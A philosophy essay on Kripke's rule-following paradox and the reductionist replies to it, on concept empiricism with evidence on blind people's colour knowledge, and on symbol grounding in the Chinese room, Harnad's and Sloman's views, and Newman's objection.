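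Kripke agreed that the suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic lets Ava remember her past perfectly and cite any fact about her mind or behaviour. So the problem is what makes it true that she meant plus, not how she knows it. The sceptic can ask the same question tomorrow about today, so if no fact settled what she meant in the past, none settles what she means now.

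Ava might say she was following a general instruction to count out x marbles, count out y more, and then count the whole heap. The sceptic answers that by "count" she meant "quount". Quounting a heap is the same as counting it, unless someone formed the heap from two heaps and one of them had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If she explains "count" by another instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret that one too. Mentioning a feeling or mental image that came with her sums doesn't help either, because the same feeling or image could accompany quus-sums.

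### What Ava is disposed to answer

A disposition is a more promising candidate. In the simplest version, Ava means plus if she is disposed to answer any question "x + y?" with the sum. She had never come across 68 + 57, but she was disposed to answer 125, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody drops it. Kripke made three objections to this view.

One problem is that Ava's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, and Ava's dispositions will then fit both functions.

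Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that a glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, Ava would give the sum of numbers that are out of her reach if her dispositions could operate on them. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, thought that Kripke had not shown what was wrong with such idealisations. But he warned that some are illegitimate. The fact that a tortoise would outrun a hare if it were much bigger and faster doesn't mean that it can outrun one. By 2015 he thought that Ava's case was like the tortoise's. She would need a brain the size of the universe to deal with the largest numbers. With a brain like that she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that this gives her the potential to be world champion.

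This seems too pessimistic about addition. On paper, Ava can add one column at a time, remembering only whether to carry a one. For 68 + 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries one, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. A column can contain only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. If she has the right disposition for each, those dispositions determine the sum of any two numbers, however long. She would need more paper and a longer life to add the largest numbers, but not a larger brain. Burgess (2016) reports in *Kripke on Functionalism* that Kripke himself explained in a 1984 lecture how a machine with fixed memory can add, although it can't multiply.

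Kripke's second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Ben always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he is adding and getting it wrong. But if he means whatever function fits his dispositions, he means one for which 28 is the right answer. This is the disjunction problem again. Any definition that equates correct answers with the answers someone is disposed to give makes error impossible.

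The last objection would apply even if Ava's dispositions matched addition perfectly. We could then predict from them that she *will* answer 125. But if she means plus, she *should* answer 125, even when she is too tired to get it right. Kripke calls the relation between meaning and future action "normative, not descriptive".

### An adding machine

Kripke argued that comparing Ava to an adding machine doesn't avoid these problems, because they arise even for machines whose workings engineers understand completely. If the gear that carries the one has jammed, a mechanical adding machine will give 28 for 19 + 19, just as Ben does. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it is adding badly or computing Ben's function perfectly. Every machine also wears out. If one stops for good after a million correct sums, its behaviour fits addition and every other function that agrees with addition on those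 million.

Saying that the machine would always give the sum if it didn't malfunction doesn't show that physical facts make the sum correct. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and as Burgess explains Kripke's point, no physical property corresponds to "is malfunctioning" by itself. "Is malfunctioning if considered as an adding machine" may well express a physical property, but so may "is malfunctioning if considered as a machine that never carries", and the physical facts don't determine which way to consider the machine. We can ask the designer of a real adding machine, but there would be nobody to ask if an identical machine fell from the sky, and nobody designed the brain.

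A small computer may have a working adding circuit that stores each result in eight binary digits, which can represent only the whole numbers from 0 to 255. Given 200 and 100, the circuit produces 44, which is 300 − 256. One engineer may say that it was adding and ran out of room. Another may say that it correctly added modulo 256, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. Both descriptions of the circuit are accurate.

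However, a circuit that computed quus would need a part that checks whether either input is 57 or more and, if so, makes the output 5. An ordinary adding machine has no such part, so an engineer who opened it could rule out quus without asking the designer. The remaining interpretations are far fewer than those Putnam found for his stone, because they have to fit the machine's causal structure.

Kripke hoped to extend the argument from computer programs to other forms of functionalism. Burgess says he can't see how this would work against Lewis's version, which defines mental states by what *typically* causes them and what they typically cause. Such a definition allows for occasional breakdowns without using the word "malfunction".

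### Conditions in which nobody makes mistakes

A reductionist could allow for error by counting only the dispositions that Ava has in ideal conditions. They must then describe those conditions without intentional terms, and the conditions must exclude mistakes. Boghossian argues that no description can do both, because what someone believes about one thing depends on what else they believe. Suppose that Neil sees a currawong, a large black-and-white bird, and takes it for a magpie. He may think that magpies look like this, or that only magpies live nearby, or he may trust someone who told him that it is a magpie. Ideal conditions for using "magpie" must exclude every belief that could mislead him, and the list of such beliefs may be endless. To exclude them all in physical terms, we would already need a physical account of what it is to have each belief.

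Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that arithmetic is simpler. On his account, Ava means plus if, when she is clear-headed, she gives the sum almost every time, and the proportion of other answers approaches zero as the questions continue. Being clear-headed means not being drunk, exhausted or drugged, and a physiologist could describe those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person might give sums while meaning some quus-like function, and so be wrong by her own standard. But a reductionist who identifies meaning plus with having Warren's disposition will deny that there could be such a person. Ben is a better counterexample, because he forgets to carry even when he is sober and rested, so by Warren's definition he isn't making a mistake.

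The obvious remedy is to consider more of Ben's dispositions. If we gave him two heaps of 19 marbles, he would count 38 and might then correct his answer. The hypothesis that he is bad at adding fits his dispositions as a whole better than the hypothesis that he has mastered a strange function. Henry Jackman has argued that Kripke's objections work only against theories that base the meaning of each expression on a separate disposition. Boghossian's argument about magpies is also strongest against such theories, and weaker against Lewis's method, which defines all of a person's beliefs together. But this remedy requires one interpretation to fit the dispositions better than another, and a reductionist has to explain what makes it better.

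### Why plus fits better than quus

Lewis answered in 1983 that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, and quadding is "worse by a disjunction". When someone's behaviour fits both, Lewis holds that she means adding, because it is more natural.

A shorter definition isn't enough to favor plus, because the length of a definition depends on which words we start with. Let "x quinus y" be 5 if both numbers are less than 57, and their sum otherwise. People who grew up with "quus" and "quinus" would have to define our "plus" as quus when both numbers are less than 57 and quinus otherwise. To them, plus would look like the artificial function. Lewis therefore needed naturalness to be a feature of the world, not of a language. He already used naturalness for another purpose, to explain which regularities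 are laws of nature.

Boghossian objected in 2015 that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties, such as charge, and mathematical functions. This is a serious gap in Lewis's answer. A more common objection is that Ava knows what she means immediately, without comparing functions for naturalness. This objection seems weaker, because people can also tell they are drinking water without doing any chemistry. Burgess compares Lewis's idea to a diamond-cutter's tap, which splits a crystal along planes that were already there, and says he can only respond to the idea with an incredulous stare.

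Ruth Millikan's answer, in a 1990 paper, relies on selected functions. Male hoverflies intercept females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. Countless rules fit every turn hoverflies have made so far but differ for some angle that none of them has yet met. Millikan argued that the fly is supposed to follow the simple rule, because conforming to it explains how its ancestors caught females. This gives the fly a standard it can fail to meet, without any designer. Burgess denies that evolution can do this, arguing that a Darwinian can say that the heart pumps blood, but not that it is *for* pumping blood. That objection fails if Millikan's definition of a function is acceptable, but her account has two other difficulties. For "plus", as for "carburettor", she has to derive the function from a mechanism for learning. She also has to assume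 that the simple rule explains the ancestors' success and that a deviant rule with the same results so far does not.

Paul Horwich held in *Meaning* (1998) that a word's meaning consists in the basic regularity that explains how someone uses it. For "plus", one candidate is that Ava accepts these two equations for all numbers:

- x + 0 = x
- x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1.

The equations determine every sum. For example, starting from 68 + 0 = 68 and applying the second equation 57 times gives 68 + 57 = 125. Ava's mistakes then count as interference, like the friction that slows a rolling ball. Horwich still has to give a physical account of "accepts" and explain why the regularity has no exception for numbers Ava will never reach.

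Lewis, Millikan and Horwich all assume, as physicists do, that when two rules fit the same facts, the simpler one may explain them. Every observation of falling bodies fits the usual law of gravity, but it also fits a law that is the same until the year 3000 and different afterwards. If this is no reason to doubt the usual law, a reductionist may reject quus by the same standard.

The comparison is imperfect because falling bodies obey the law, while Ava will never give the sum of two enormous numbers. The gas laws are a closer match, because they describe ideal gases and no real gas is ideal. Boghossian credits Fodor with observing that physicists accept these laws without knowing everything that would be true if gases were ideal. Kripke's argument shows that physical facts fix meaning only with the help of simplicity and idealisation. Physicists need both for other purposes, so the argument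 doesn't seem to show that physical facts are especially bad at fixing meaning.

### Agreement with other people

In the solution that Kripke found in Wittgenstein, no fact about Ava makes it true that she means plus, but people are *entitled to say* that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes aren't bizarre. Saying it is useful because someone who wants to buy five apples needs to know which grocers count as other people do.

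If this is right, a reductionist has nothing to define. Boghossian argues that the position is unstable, because saying that some sentences state facts and others don't treats truth as a real property that some sentences lack. But whether a sentence is true depends on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are none about truth either. He also doubts that we require people to agree with us before we credit them with understanding a word. If Ben knew that he was drunk, he would require Ava to match only his correct answers before he credited her with understanding "plus", so he might as well require her to give the correct sum.

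One could also define the correct answer as the one most people in a community are disposed to give. Crispin Wright once defended a view of this sort. Boghossian replies that if a cow on a dark night can fool one person into calling it a horse, it can fool 17,000 people like her, so their word "horse" would mean "horse or cow". A community's dispositions are also finite, like an individual's. Wright had never claimed that agreement gives words an objective meaning. Wright (1984) restates his view that agreement supports only a "thinner" notion of correctness, and that a community ultimately does no better than one person alone at giving words objective meaning.

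### Whether meaning is normative

The objection that dispositions determine what Ava will answer, and not what she should, depends on the claim that facts about meaning have consequences for what people ought to do. The best-known argument for this claim starts from the undisputed point that if Ava means green by "green", it is correct for her to apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green. "Correct" seems normative, so it seems to follow that she ought to use "green" in some ways and not in others.

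Robert Brandom gives norms a larger role in *Making It Explicit* (1994), arguing that what a claim means depends on what it commits the speaker to and what would entitle her to make it. Someone who says that a ball is red, for example, commits herself to its being coloured. These commitments exist because people treat one another as committed or entitled. Brandom denies that anyone could describe the use that determines meaning in purely naturalistic terms, so on his view a physical definition of meaning would first require a physical definition of these norms. But norms may not answer the sceptic. Critics have argued that a pattern of noises has more than one interpretation, even together with rules about who may make which noise.

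Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that meaningful words have conditions of correct use but deny that any "ought" follows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) explains, they think "correct" can simply sort uses into two kinds, such as true and false. If Ava calls a ripe tomato green, what she says is false, but whether she has done anything she ought not to do is a further question.

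The obligation has also proved hard to state. Ava can't have a duty to apply "green" to every green thing, because there are far too many. Daniel Whiting suggests that she *may* apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green, and that other considerations can outweigh this rule, as when she has a duty to lie. Hattiangadi replies that if neither Ava nor her listeners care whether she is telling the truth, even this weak obligation disappears. An obligation that depends on what people want is not a special feature of meaning, just as rain is not normative merely because people who want to stay dry should take an umbrella.

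Claudine Verheggen argues that facts about meaning, unlike facts about rain, always dictate something to a person who intends to say anything meaningful, although what they dictate depends on what that person wants. Similarly, under the rules of chess, a player who wants to castle must move the king and a rook in a certain way. Glüer and Wikforss reply that someone may want to say something meaningful without caring whether it is correct.

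Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss have the better case. Dummett was right that speakers aim at truth as players aim to win, but that aim is part of asserting something. A novelist uses "green" with its usual meaning without trying to say what is true.

Removing the "ought" answers Kripke's third objection, but the reductionist still faces the objections about finite dispositions and mistakes, which can be stated without any "ought". Some fact must still determine that 125 is correct and 5 incorrect for Ava's word.

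### Moore's open question

Kripke's third objection resembles an argument that G. E. Moore gave in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Someone can agree that a thing is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "pleasant", Moore argued, this would be like asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. He thought the same argument applied to any definition of "good" in natural terms, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

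In the same way, someone could know everything about what Ava would answer and still sensibly ask what she *should* answer, or which function she means. Boghossian notes that Kripke apparently thought a disposition could match a meaning in every case and still not be identical to it, because the concept of a disposition is descriptive and the concept of meaning isn't.

An open question is good evidence that two expressions differ in meaning, but they may still stand for the same property. Whether water is H2O, for example, was once an open question. Allan Gibbard applies this distinction to meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, he holds that the concept of meaning is normative but the property is not. Gibbard himself has drawn the parallel with Moore. If being good consists in being pleasant, then goodness is a natural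 property, but the claim that it consists in being pleasant is still an ethical claim.

So the failure of synonymy doesn't rule out an a posteriori identity between meaning plus and some physical property. But such an identity has to hold in every possible case, so a disposition that fits plus and quus equally well can't be identical with meaning plus. The reductionist can appeal to an a posteriori identity to answer the objection about what Ava should say, but still has to find a physical property that distinguishes her from someone who means quus.

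Boghossian and Hattiangadi have each argued that there is no such property. If physical facts leave the choice open and Ava nevertheless means plus, then her meaning doesn't even supervene on the physical. There could be two people with the same brains, histories and surroundings, one of whom means plus while the other means a function that differs from plus only for numbers neither will ever reach. This is very hard to believe. If the physical facts left the choice open, it would be easier to accept that neither person means one of these functions rather than the other, as with the circuit that turns 300 into 44.

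## Having a concept: concept empiricism and symbol grounding

Chess players use the word "threat" without difficulty, though Sloman thinks nobody can define it in the language of physics. This looks suspicious if concept empiricism is true, that is, if people acquire every concept either by experiencing instances of it or by building it from concepts they acquired that way. A word like "threat" or "meaning" must then have a definition, stand for something people experience directly, as they experience red, or be empty. Anyone who thinks a concept can be indefinable and still legitimate needs to describe another way of acquiring concepts.

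Sloman (2002), in *Getting meaning off the ground*, suggests that concept empiricism is tempting because there seem to be only two ways to learn a new concept. A teacher can define "prime number" in terms of division and remainder, or a child can taste kiwi fruit and somehow get the concept of that taste. He distinguishes concept empiricism from the view that all *knowledge* comes from experience, since neither implies the other. An animal born with a concept of snakes would still have to look to find out whether one was in the grass.

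### Copies of impressions

David Hume gave the classic version in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He held that simple ideas are copies of "impressions", his word for sensations and feelings, and that complex ideas, such as the idea of a golden mountain, are combinations of simple ones. In 1748 he used this to test suspicious philosophical terms by asking which impression the supposed idea comes from. If we can't find one, he thought, we should suspect that the term has no meaning.

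Hume applied the test to causation, and his result should worry reductionists. He found that when one billiard ball strikes another, we see one movement follow another but have no impression of a necessary connection between them. He traced the idea of that connection to the feeling of expecting the second movement, a habit the mind forms after seeing many collisions. Almost every physical definition of attempting, believing and meaning uses the word "cause", so a strict concept empiricist has as much trouble with the physical vocabulary as with the concepts that reductionists want to define in it.

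Hume admitted one exception to his doctrine. If a man who has seen every shade of blue except one is shown the others in order, he will notice a gap, and Hume thought the man could form an idea of the missing shade. Hume dismissed the case as too unusual to matter. But the man gets this idea from the shade's place in a series, without experiencing an instance or learning a definition, and the doctrine excludes acquiring an idea that way.

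Sloman's version of Immanuel Kant's objection is that nobody can have experiences without already having the concepts used in them. To learn "triangle" from triangles, a child must first see them, which involves separating a figure from its background, grouping fragments into lines, and detecting that the lines are straight and enclose a region. A creature with no grasp of space would have nothing to abstract the concept from. Kant could not explain where the necessary concepts came from, but Sloman can appeal to evolution. A deer can see and run with the herd shortly after birth, so it can hardly have learned about space by bumping into things.

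An empiricist can reply that detecting edges is different from having a *concept* of an edge, since an autofocus camera detects edges too. Kant himself called space a form of intuition, not a concept. The reply is fair, but an empiricist who makes it concedes that what a child gets from seeing triangles depends on inherited machinery as well as on the triangles.

Modern concept empiricists make this concession. Lawrence Barsalou proposed in "Perceptual Symbol Systems" (1999) that the brain stores parts of the perceptual states a person attends to. On his account, records of many cars combine into a "simulator", which can partly re-create the experience of a car when none is present, and to think about cars is to run such simulations. He extended this to abstract concepts. Someone who is told that a balloon is above a cloud can simulate the scene, look up and find that the simulation matches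 what they see. Barsalou suggested that people acquire a simple concept of truth from such comparisons.

Jesse Prinz argued in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002) that all human concepts are copies of perceptual representations, or combinations of such copies. But he separated what a concept is made of from what it is about, which depends on what the concept reliably detects and what caused the person to acquire it. A chess player might represent threats with memories of boards and of the sound of the word "check", and these memories could be about threats even if no definition connected them. Prinz's version therefore doesn't imply that "threat" must be definable, directly experienced or empty. That conclusion follows only from a doctrine about where a concept's content comes from, such as Hume's.

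### Solubility, genes and valence

Carnap began as a defender of something close to Hume's doctrine and found that it failed for ordinary scientific words. In 1936 he considered defining "soluble" in terms of observations:

x is soluble in water if and only if, whenever someone puts x in water, x dissolves.

In the logic he was using, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water would therefore count as soluble. Carnap replaced the definition with what he called a reduction sentence:

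If someone puts x in water, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves.

This gives the right result for anything put in water, and no result for anything else. Chemists can add more sentences, for example about substances with the same composition, but these never completely define "soluble" in terms of observations.

By 1956 Carnap had extended this idea to entire theories. "Correspondence rules" connect some of a theory's terms with observations, for example temperature with a thermometer reading. The other terms are connected with observations only through the theory's postulates. He concluded that observations give theoretical terms only a partial interpretation, and that scientists can always add more rules.

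The early history of genetics shows how this works. Gregor Mendel crossed round-seeded pea plants with wrinkled-seeded ones. All the offspring had round seeds, but when he bred from these offspring, about a quarter of the next generation's seeds were wrinkled. This happens because each plant has two hereditary factors for seed shape and passes on one of them at random. If R is the factor for round seeds and r the factor for wrinkled ones, two Rr parents produce RR, Rr, rR and rr equally often, and only rr seeds are wrinkled.

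In 1909 Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" for such factors, without claiming to know what they were made of. Biologists understood the word through the theory, and breeding experiments connected the theory with things they could see. They could not define a gene as whatever makes seeds look round or wrinkled, because an RR seed looks the same as an Rr one. Similarly, chemists explained the composition of water by saying that oxygen has a valence of two and hydrogen of one, long before anyone had observed an atom.

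These concepts fail Hume's test, because nobody had experienced a gene or could define one in terms of experience. Biologists later found out what genes are made of, which made it hard for an empiricist to dismiss them as a useful fiction. Science is therefore the best evidence that people can acquire a concept by learning a theory. It also shows that a concept can be legitimate without being definable in terms of observations, though such a concept may still be physical, as valence is.

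### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke told of a studious blind man who announced that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke and Hume both thought that a person blind from birth could have no idea of colour, and psychologists have since tested this.

Blind people understand much more about colour than Locke expected. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, review evidence that blind children know that only physical objects have colours and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. Blind adults know that orange is more like red than blue. According to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), a later experiment at Johns Hopkins University found that they understand why two bananas are likely to be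 the same colour.

Kim and colleagues then tested more detailed knowledge, comparing 20 adults who were blind from birth with 20 sighted adults in the laboratory and 35 more online. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, first by one feature and then by another. The researchers calculated how often people in each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's results with the sighted group's. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order of similarity, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

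The researchers also wanted to know whether blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. If so, blind and sighted people should agree most about features that are easy to describe. The researchers measured ease of description by how few words the sighted participants used for their piles and how much they agreed on those words.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description (higher is easier) |
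|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The pattern was the opposite of the prediction. Colour was the easiest feature to describe, but the groups agreed on it least. Sighted people sorted the animals into white, pink, black, yellow, brown and grey piles, while the blind group's results showed no such piles. Blind participants tended to sort by kind instead. Their colour piles correlated with evolutionary distance at 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the sighted group. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly *infer* an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they infer that bats have the skin texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

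Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, offer a different explanation of the result for colour. Sighted people could easily describe the typical colours of animals when asked, but this makes little difference if what they normally say doesn't help anyone learn those colours. People seldom tell one another that elephants are grey, for example. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence about how much blind people could learn from hearing such descriptions.

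Concept empiricists can point out that the groups differed most on the only feature in the table that people can't perceive by touch. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* interprets the results as a sign that blind people's visual knowledge is limited. It also mentions an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the right colours of fruit and vegetables, but didn't use colour when asked to sort them into groups.

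But having a concept is different from knowing which things it applies to. Someone who doesn't know that whales are mammals may still have the concept of a mammal. In Sloman's terms, understanding comes before knowing, because a person must understand a question before they can know the answer. A blind person must already have a concept of grey to wonder whether hippos are grey, so their not knowing the answer isn't evidence for Hume's view.

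A better reply for Hume's followers is that a blind person's concept of red is complex, something like "the property of surfaces that people detect with their eyes and that blood shares with ripe tomatoes". Touch could supply the concept of a surface. This reply preserves the doctrine but gives up Locke's conclusion, because someone with this concept can think and talk about the same colour that sighted people see, even though they can't recognise it by looking or know what it is like to see it. Alfonso Caramazza, who co-wrote *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (2018), told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red as everyone learns about quarks.

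In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Wang and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging to compare how sighted people and people blind from birth or early life store knowledge of the colours of objects. Some regions supported this knowledge only in the sighted group, but a region in the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe supported it in both. They concluded that the brain has at least two kinds of knowledge about objects, one derived from the senses and the other from language and reasoning.

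An empiricist could say that only the regions specific to sighted people contain a genuine colour concept. An opponent can answer that sighted people also have a non-sensory colour concept and may use it when they talk about roses. Brain imaging can't settle this, because it shows where the brain stores knowledge, not how people acquired the concepts. The region that blind and sighted people share might contain descriptions whose simplest parts come from touch and hearing.

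### The Chinese room and the dictionary

Symbol grounding raises a similar problem for machines. In 1980 John Searle imagined being locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he doesn't understand. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Searle would be doing everything a computer running the same program does, but he still would not understand Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

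The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand a word. That doesn't settle the matter, because a process in his head could have capacities he lacked, just as Block's little men could register a threat to a queen without being able to play chess. But the room also has nothing to connect the Chinese characters with horses, so nobody in it could obey a request in Chinese to point to one.

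Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, starts from this deficiency. He asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more Chinese words, and because the dictionary is finite, anyone who keeps looking them up must eventually return to a word they have already seen. Someone who speaks another language might succeed with great effort, as code-breakers do, by relying on their knowledge of the world. Someone with no first language would have nothing to rely on. Harnad thinks a machine that only manipulates symbols is in this position, so its symbols would have only derived meaning, like the words in a book.

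A common reply was that programmers only need to connect the symbols to the world "in the right way". Harnad answers that making this connection is most of the problem. A horse casts indefinitely many shapes on the retina, and they blend into the shapes cast by donkeys and mules. A system that could tell which shapes were horses would already have done much of what we call thinking. If every entry in the Chinese dictionary were connected in this way to what it stands for, a learner would hardly need the definitions.

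His solution has three parts:

1. *Iconic representations* are copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. By comparing them, a system can tell whether two things look alike, but not what they are.
2. *Categorical representations* keep only the features that distinguish members of a category from the things it might confuse them with. Some are innate, but a system has to learn most of them, perhaps with a neural network that adjusts itself when told whether it has named something correctly. "Horse" is then the name of the category that one such detector picks out.
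3. *Symbolic representations* combine these names. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, a system can define "zebra" as "horse & stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from this description.

According to Harnad, the icons and detectors don't mean anything by themselves, any more than the image in a camera does. Meaning requires names that a system can combine into sentences, and it belongs to the system if the system can also discriminate, identify and describe the things its sentences are about. Grounding is a strong answer to the claim that meaning always depends on an interpreter, because a robot that sorts horses from donkeys does so however anyone interprets its symbols. Harnad also answered Searle, who could take over a robot's symbols without understanding them, by arguing that Searle could not take over its vision without seeing.

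However, Harnad's solution has difficulties both with the words it grounds directly in perception and with those it defines by combining them. A horse detector that has never been exposed to mules may respond to them as well, so Harnad faces the same disjunction problem as Dretske and Fodor. "Zebra" is also an unusually favourable example of a word defined by combining others. Nobody could define "gene" by joining the names of things that people recognise by sight, and the words in this dispute, such as "believes" and "means", are more like "gene" than "zebra".

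### Tethering a theory to the world

Sloman considers symbol grounding a form of concept empiricism and thinks it wrongly puts links to the senses first. On his view, a symbol gets most of its meaning from its place in a theory or another structure that a system uses. The axioms of a theory limit its possible interpretations, which gives its words some meaning before anyone connects them to particular things. Links to the senses then make that meaning more definite.

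His example is projective geometry, which includes these two axioms:

- Any two lines meet in exactly one point.
- Any two points lie on exactly one line.

If we swap "point" with "line" and "meet in" with "lie on", each axiom turns into the other. The same is true throughout this geometry, so we can interpret "point" as referring to lines and "line" as referring to points without making any axiom false. The axioms determine how points and lines are related but not which are which.

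A smaller example shows how much a tether can do. Suppose that three towns, A, B and C, have one road between each pair. A machine stores six names and these facts:

- P1 touches L1 and L3.
- P2 touches L1 and L2.
- P3 touches L2 and L3.

A town and a road "touch" if the road runs into the town, and the machine also stores that there are no other contacts. There are twelve ways to match the names with the towns and roads that make everything stored true. The Ps are towns in six of them and roads in the rest. If a sensor activates "P1" whenever the machine is in town A, only two interpretations remain, and the Ps are towns in both. If another sensor connects "L1" with the road from A to B, only one is left. Two sensors have then settled what all six names refer to, although the machine has never encountered the other four things.

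This explains how people can have concepts of things they can't perceive. Sloman suggests that blind people already understand surfaces whose texture or warmth varies from place to place, and that colour is another property of the same type. To understand colour words, they may only need to fill in a few details of a structure they share with sighted people. The man in Hume's example who imagines a missing shade of blue also fills in a gap, but a smaller one.

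In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman argued that suitably programmed computers can understand symbols. One problem he discussed is that "true" and "false" are as interchangeable as "point" and "line", as in the circuit that computes either "and" or "or". Sloman looked for a difference in how a whole system uses the two values. For example, true beliefs are generally the ones that allow the system to satisfy its desires by planning. A robot that acted on its false beliefs would keep driving to the wrong town.

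### Newman's objection

The example of the towns and roads works only because "touches" already has a meaning. The mathematician Max Newman noticed the importance of this in 1928, when he criticized Russell's claim that we know only the *structure* of the physical world. Newman argued that any collection with enough things in it has any structure you like.

To see why, we can number any six spoons from 1 to 6 and let "touches" hold between spoons with neighbouring numbers, and also between 6 and 1. If P1, L1, P2, L2, P3 and L3 name the spoons in that order, everything the machine has stored is true of them, even if they are in different houses. If nothing determines what "touches" means, the machine's theory implies only that there are at least six things.

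The two sensors don't help much in that case. They connect "P1" with town A and "L1" with a road, but the other four names could still refer to spoons, as long as "touches" stands for a suitable relation. This is a serious problem for Sloman's claim that a structure gives its symbols meaning before anything connects them to the world, because the structure gives them almost no meaning.

Hilary Putnam developed related arguments from the 1970s onwards, and in one he showed that we can change what every word refers to without changing the truth of any sentence. Suppose Ben is bald, and we exchange him with the Moon throughout, so that "Ben" refers to the Moon and "bald" applies to the Moon instead of to Ben. "Ben is bald" is still true. If we do the same with every other word, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. Let π be a function that exchanges objects in this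 way, and let F be the set of things a predicate applies to. Then a is in F exactly when π(a) is in π(F), the set we get by applying π to each member of F. So even a complete list of true sentences, including reports of observations, doesn't determine what its words refer to.

An obvious answer is that "Ben" refers to Ben because Ben, and not the Moon, causes people to use the name in the relevant way. Putnam replied that this merely adds another sentence to the theory, and that we can reinterpret "causes" too. David Lewis answered in 1984 that the causal link does not depend on what anyone says about it. If horses activate a robot's detector, they do so whether or not the robot has a word for causation. Lewis was right, and his answer supports Harnad, because it means that something other than sentences has to connect a theory with the world.

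### How much contact a theory needs

Connecting all the observational words with detectors isn't enough if the theoretical ones are left free, as William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman pointed out in 1985. Suppose that "seed", "round" and "wrinkled" have their usual meanings, but "gene" and "passes on" may stand for anything. Then to say that some things are related as the theory of genes requires is to say only that the theory's observable predictions are correct and that the world contains enough things, so the "genes" could still be spoons.

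The remedy is to restrict which *relations* count. Genes are supposed to cause seeds to be round, which spoons in a drawer don't do. If "cause" has its usual meaning, the theory can be true only if something in the plants affects the seeds. Newman's objection therefore does not refute Ramsey-Lewis definitions, which keep the word "cause". Places and times restrict the possible interpretations further, so perhaps a theory needs only a few such relations and some well-placed observations.

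A reductionist who writes such a definition can use the word "cause", but a thinker whose concepts are in question can't rely on someone else's understanding of the word. In his 1985 paper, Sloman suggests a possible substitute for that understanding. If a system uses its internal structures to guide its actions and predict the results, the environment has to match those structures well enough for the predictions to come true. A robot might plan to drive from A to C through B. If it arrives where it expected to, and can do the same for other routes, its stored facts correspond to the roads. Numbering spoons to match the stored facts wouldn't explain why the robot keeps arriving at the right town. This is a better reply to Newman than anything Sloman says about axioms, because it depends on what a running system does and not only on which interpretations would make its sentences true.

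The robot doesn't need a detector for every symbol, so this is not quite Harnad's position. But it does need real contact with the world. Sloman accepts this, saying that without any causal connection, a thinker could think only about some abstract possible world, not about the actual world or things in it such as the Tower of London. Harnad and Sloman are therefore closer than Sloman's criticism of grounding suggests. Some symbols do need links that are not themselves symbols, as Harnad says, but Sloman is right that most concepts need neither such a link of their own nor a definition in terms of concepts that have one.

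They still disagree about how indirect the contact can be. Sloman imagines a program that controls cameras and mechanical arms, and a copy of it that can only receive messages from people through a terminal. He thinks the copy could think about the same world, as a blind and paralysed person could by talking and listening. The copy is still in causal contact with the world through other people, just as palaeontologists are in contact with dinosaurs through fossils.

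The causal theory of names, which Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan proposed, gives this some support. *Reference* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a name refers to whatever a suitable causal history links it to, even if the speaker cannot describe it. A person who knows nothing about Cicero except that someone mentioned him can still ask who Cicero was.

In *Vector Grounding?*, a reply to work on language models, Harnad insists that words can ground other words only for someone who has already grounded enough of them directly. Otherwise, a learner who looks up a word finds only more words they don't understand. *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* describes someone who finds an encyclopaedia in Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read, along with a short key to the script. The key contains far less information than the encyclopaedia but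 makes all of it understandable, though only to readers whose own language is already connected to the world. The example therefore doesn't show that so little contact with the world would be enough for someone learning a first language.

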